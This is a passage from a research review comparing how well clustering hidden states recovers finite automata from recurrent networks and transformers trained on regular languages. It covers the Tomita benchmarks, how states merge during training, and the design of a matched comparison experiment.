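These results are hard to reconcile with those of Muškardin and colleagues, whose logistic regression separated every state in 91% of networks. Their languages included a regular expression from the earlier study. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 training strings per language and required only a threshold accuracy, while Muškardin and colleagues used 50,000 and trained until the network was perfect on held-out strings for three epochs in a row.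 Muškardin and colleagues also appear to have scored the classifiers on the vectors used to fit them, which makes perfect separation easier.

### Success by language and architecture

A nearly perfect clustering can still yield a wrong automaton, so the success rate of the whole procedure is a stricter test. In their 2017 study, Wang and colleagues applied k-means, the majority vote and minimisation to second-order networks. These networks multiply the hidden vector by a different weight matrix for each input symbol, much as a DFA has a separate column of transitions for each symbol. They trained ten networks on each Tomita language and tried every k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 extractions for each language.

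They recovered the correct automaton in 100% of extractions for Tomita 1, 50% for Tomita 3 and 75% on average. Some failures were inevitable because k was too small. The training data contained no strings shorter than three symbols, and the automata for some languages needed extra states to reject short strings. The automaton extracted for Tomita 4, the running example, had five states instead of four.

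They also extracted automata from networks for the running example at different stages of training. The table gives accuracy.

| Training epochs | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Automaton, length 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 0.33% | 0.14% |
| 30 | 99% | 0.44% | 0.24% |
| 40 | 100% | 0.97% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 0.78% | 100% |

The original table's caption labels these figures as errors, but the discussion treats them as accuracies, and only that reading makes sense. Almost every random string of length 200 contains "000", so a network with an accuracy below 1% accepts nearly all the strings it should reject. The automaton classifies all of them correctly, so its fidelity to the network is also below 1%.

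Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage of extraction that the automaton can outperform the network it came from, but such an automaton does not accurately describe the network. Clustering short prefixes recovered the running example from a recurrent network that could not recognise the language at length 200, just as extraction recovered Parity from transformers that failed on long strings. Recurrence alone does not guarantee that a network will keep working on longer strings.

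*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the procedure on Elman networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and MI-RNNs. MI-RNNs multiply the contributions of the input and the hidden vector instead of only adding them. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training strings.

| Language | Extraction of the correct automaton |
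|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | The highest success rates for all architectures |
| Tomita 2, 3, 4 and 7 | All architectures succeeded sometimes, but most rarely exceeded 50% |
| Tomita 5 and 6 | Only second-order networks and MI-RNNs succeeded |

Tomita 5 requires an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, and Tomita 6 requires the difference between the two counts to be a multiple of three. In both languages every symbol changes the state, as every 1 does in parity. According to one passage in the paper, only second-order networks succeeded on Tomita 5. On Tomita 2, the automata extracted from Elman networks were nearly 100% accurate on average, but only about 10% of them were exactly right.

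Wang and colleagues suggest that an LSTM or GRU may not keep its states in separate regions, because its gates can distinguish states that distance does not separate. However, Muškardin and colleagues found GRUs the easiest networks to cluster, and their languages included Tomita 5. The choice of k may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used at most 15 clusters, while k-means needed four per state in the other study, or 16 for the four states of Tomita 5. But Tomita 6 has three states, so 15 clusters should have been enough for it. The two studies also trained networks of different sizes, and nobody has varied only one of these factors.

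### How states merge during training

Neither set of results explains why a network would form a finite number of states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe tracked how these states form in a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units. They trained it on all binary strings of up to ten symbols to output whether the number of ones was odd. After every epoch, they extracted an automaton by treating prefixes whose hidden vectors coincided as one state.

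With small initial weights, the network began with few distinct states and random outputs. The automaton then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training prefix. As the training loss reached zero, states started merging, and they continued to merge until the automaton was finite. At that point the error dropped for all string lengths at the same time, and the network was correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

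Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the continuity of the network. Suppose two prefixes should get the same answers and the network is already right about one of them. Moving the other prefix's vector closer then improves its answers too, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by bringing the vectors together. Their simplified model predicts that two nearby vectors merge only if the prefixes have the same correct answers after every continuation in the training data, and

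$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest continuation, m is the length of the shorter prefix, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. G measures the scale of the initial weights as the average factor, less than one, by which each step shrinks distances. For a given N, prefixes merge more easily when they are longer or when the network's initial weights are smaller.

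The experiments support the model. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged had the same correct answers on every continuation, so the network never merged different states, which is what "merge" means for clusters. It did split states, because many pairs that could have merged did not, especially those with short prefixes. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states, and minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

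The merging also explains the sudden success on longer strings. Once every transition leads to an existing state, longer strings cannot produce new hidden vectors, so the network's behaviour at length ten determines its behaviour at length 10,000. With too little data or larger initial weights, the network still fitted every training string but kept the tree, and its accuracy at length 100 stayed at chance. An experimenter who stops training as soon as the network fits the training strings could therefore be clustering a memorised tree. Merrill and Tsilivis's finding that extraction gets easier after further training is consistent with this explanation.

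The study also includes a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. Its hidden vectors showed no clear pattern of merging, but its attention patterns merged after an initial expansion, much like the states of the recurrent network. Because the task takes two numbers as input rather than strings of increasing length, the result cannot show whether prefixes merge in a transformer trained on a regular language.

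### What happens after two vectors coincide

The account of generalisation depends on a property that only the recurrent network has. If prefixes x and y have the same hidden vector, then for any next symbol σ,

$$h(x\sigma) = f(h(x), \sigma) = f(h(y), \sigma) = h(y\sigma)$$

The same step applies to every later symbol, so x and y have the same futures, and merging them removes an entire branch of the tree.

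In a transformer, two prefixes can have the same final vector but lead to different answers once the same symbol is appended to both. A simple example is a one-layer transformer without position embeddings or a start symbol, whose final vector depends only on the last symbol and the proportion of zeros and ones. The prefixes 01 and 0011 both end in 1 and are half ones, so their final vectors are identical at every layer. Appending 1 to each gives 011, which is two-thirds ones, and 00111, which is three-fifths ones, so their vectors and the network's answers can now differ.

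In a recurrent network, two prefixes with identical state vectors keep identical vectors when the same symbols follow. The guarantee is weaker for clusters, because vectors in a cluster are only close. If each symbol reduces the distance between two vectors by 10%, a distance of 0.01 falls to about 0.00005 after 50 symbols. If each symbol increases the distance by 10%, it grows to about 1.2, and the two prefixes may end up in different clusters. The experimenter can measure this by appending the same random symbols to two prefixes from one cluster and recording the distance after each symbol, though in a transformer the distance may jump at any step.

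### A matched comparison

No published study seems to apply one clustering method to both architectures after training them on the same regular languages. Li and Cotterell trained both but compared only their accuracy. Zhang, Wei and Sun extracted automata of about 30 states from a recurrent network that stood in for the transformer, so their results can't be used to compare the two architectures' hidden vectors directly.

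The experiment would not take much compute. Both networks should be trained on the same strings, including rejected ones, with an accept or reject label at every position. With these labels, only the recurrent network has to represent q0, q1 and q2 differently in the vector being clustered, so the merge rate among states with the same label is the most informative number to compare.

A one-layer transformer and an Elman network cannot match in both width and number of parameters. A transformer of width 16 has about 3,100 weights in its attention and feed-forward steps, assuming the usual feed-forward layer of four times the width, while an Elman network with 16 units has about 320 parameters. The Elman network would need about 53 units to match the transformer's parameter count, which would give its vectors more than three times as many dimensions as the transformer's. Wang and colleagues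 matched parameter counts, which for the smaller networks implies about 33 units in the Elman network but only 16 in the LSTM. An LSTM also has a second vector, the cell state, so one with eight units already gives 16 numbers to cluster. Running the comparison once with equal widths and once with equal parameter counts would show whether the choice matters.

The rest of the procedure should be identical:

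1. Record vectors for the same prefixes in both networks, with equal numbers from each target state in each length range, for example 1–32, 33–64 and 65–100 after training on lengths up to 32.
2. Run k-means with one, two, four and eight clusters per target state, using the same scaling and the same number of random starts.
3. Build the transitions by majority vote on one set of strings and test them on another.
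4. Report merge rate, split rate, transition consistency and fidelity separately for each length range, beside the network's own correctness.
5. Repeat everything with several training seeds and with untrained networks of both kinds.

### Confounds

The main confound is that transformers and recurrent networks do not learn the same languages equally well. Ginn and colleagues write that earlier attempts to infer automata from transformers had mixed success, and that it is unclear whether transformers can learn regular languages robustly. If clustering recovered the parity automaton from a recurrent network but not from a transformer, the transformer's poor accuracy might fully explain the difference. Even within one recurrent network, ambiguity falls as accuracy rises, so a difference in accuracy between the architectures would probably be enough to produce a difference in clustering.

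The comparison should begin with languages that both architectures learn at every tested length. The two-square gridworld is a good candidate, since Adriaensen and Maene's transformers predicted it perfectly at length 100. For harder languages, the experimenter could compare networks with similar accuracy in each length range. However, finding a match may require an early checkpoint of the recurrent network, and a half-trained network may make different errors from a fully trained transformer. If the experimenter selected only the best transformers, the results would no longer describe a typical run. Publishing both the matched results and the results for all runs would show the effect of this selection.

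Training time also complicates the comparison. Recurrent states can keep merging after the network has fitted its training data, so two networks stopped at their first perfect score could be at different stages. Measuring the clusters throughout training, and for a fixed number of epochs after that score, would avoid relying on one arbitrary stopping point.

An effect of activation range could also be mistaken for an effect of architecture. In the study by Muškardin and colleagues, ambiguity was highest in Elman networks with ReLU activations, which are unbounded, like a transformer's residual stream before the final normalisation. Including both ReLU and tanh networks would show how much of the difference between transformers and recurrent networks comes from activation range alone.

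Reporting the transformer's best layer would give it extra chances to succeed, because a transformer has several vectors to cluster while a one-layer recurrent network has only one obvious choice. Choosing the layer on separate prefixes avoids this. If the recurrent network also has several layers, its layer should be chosen the same way.
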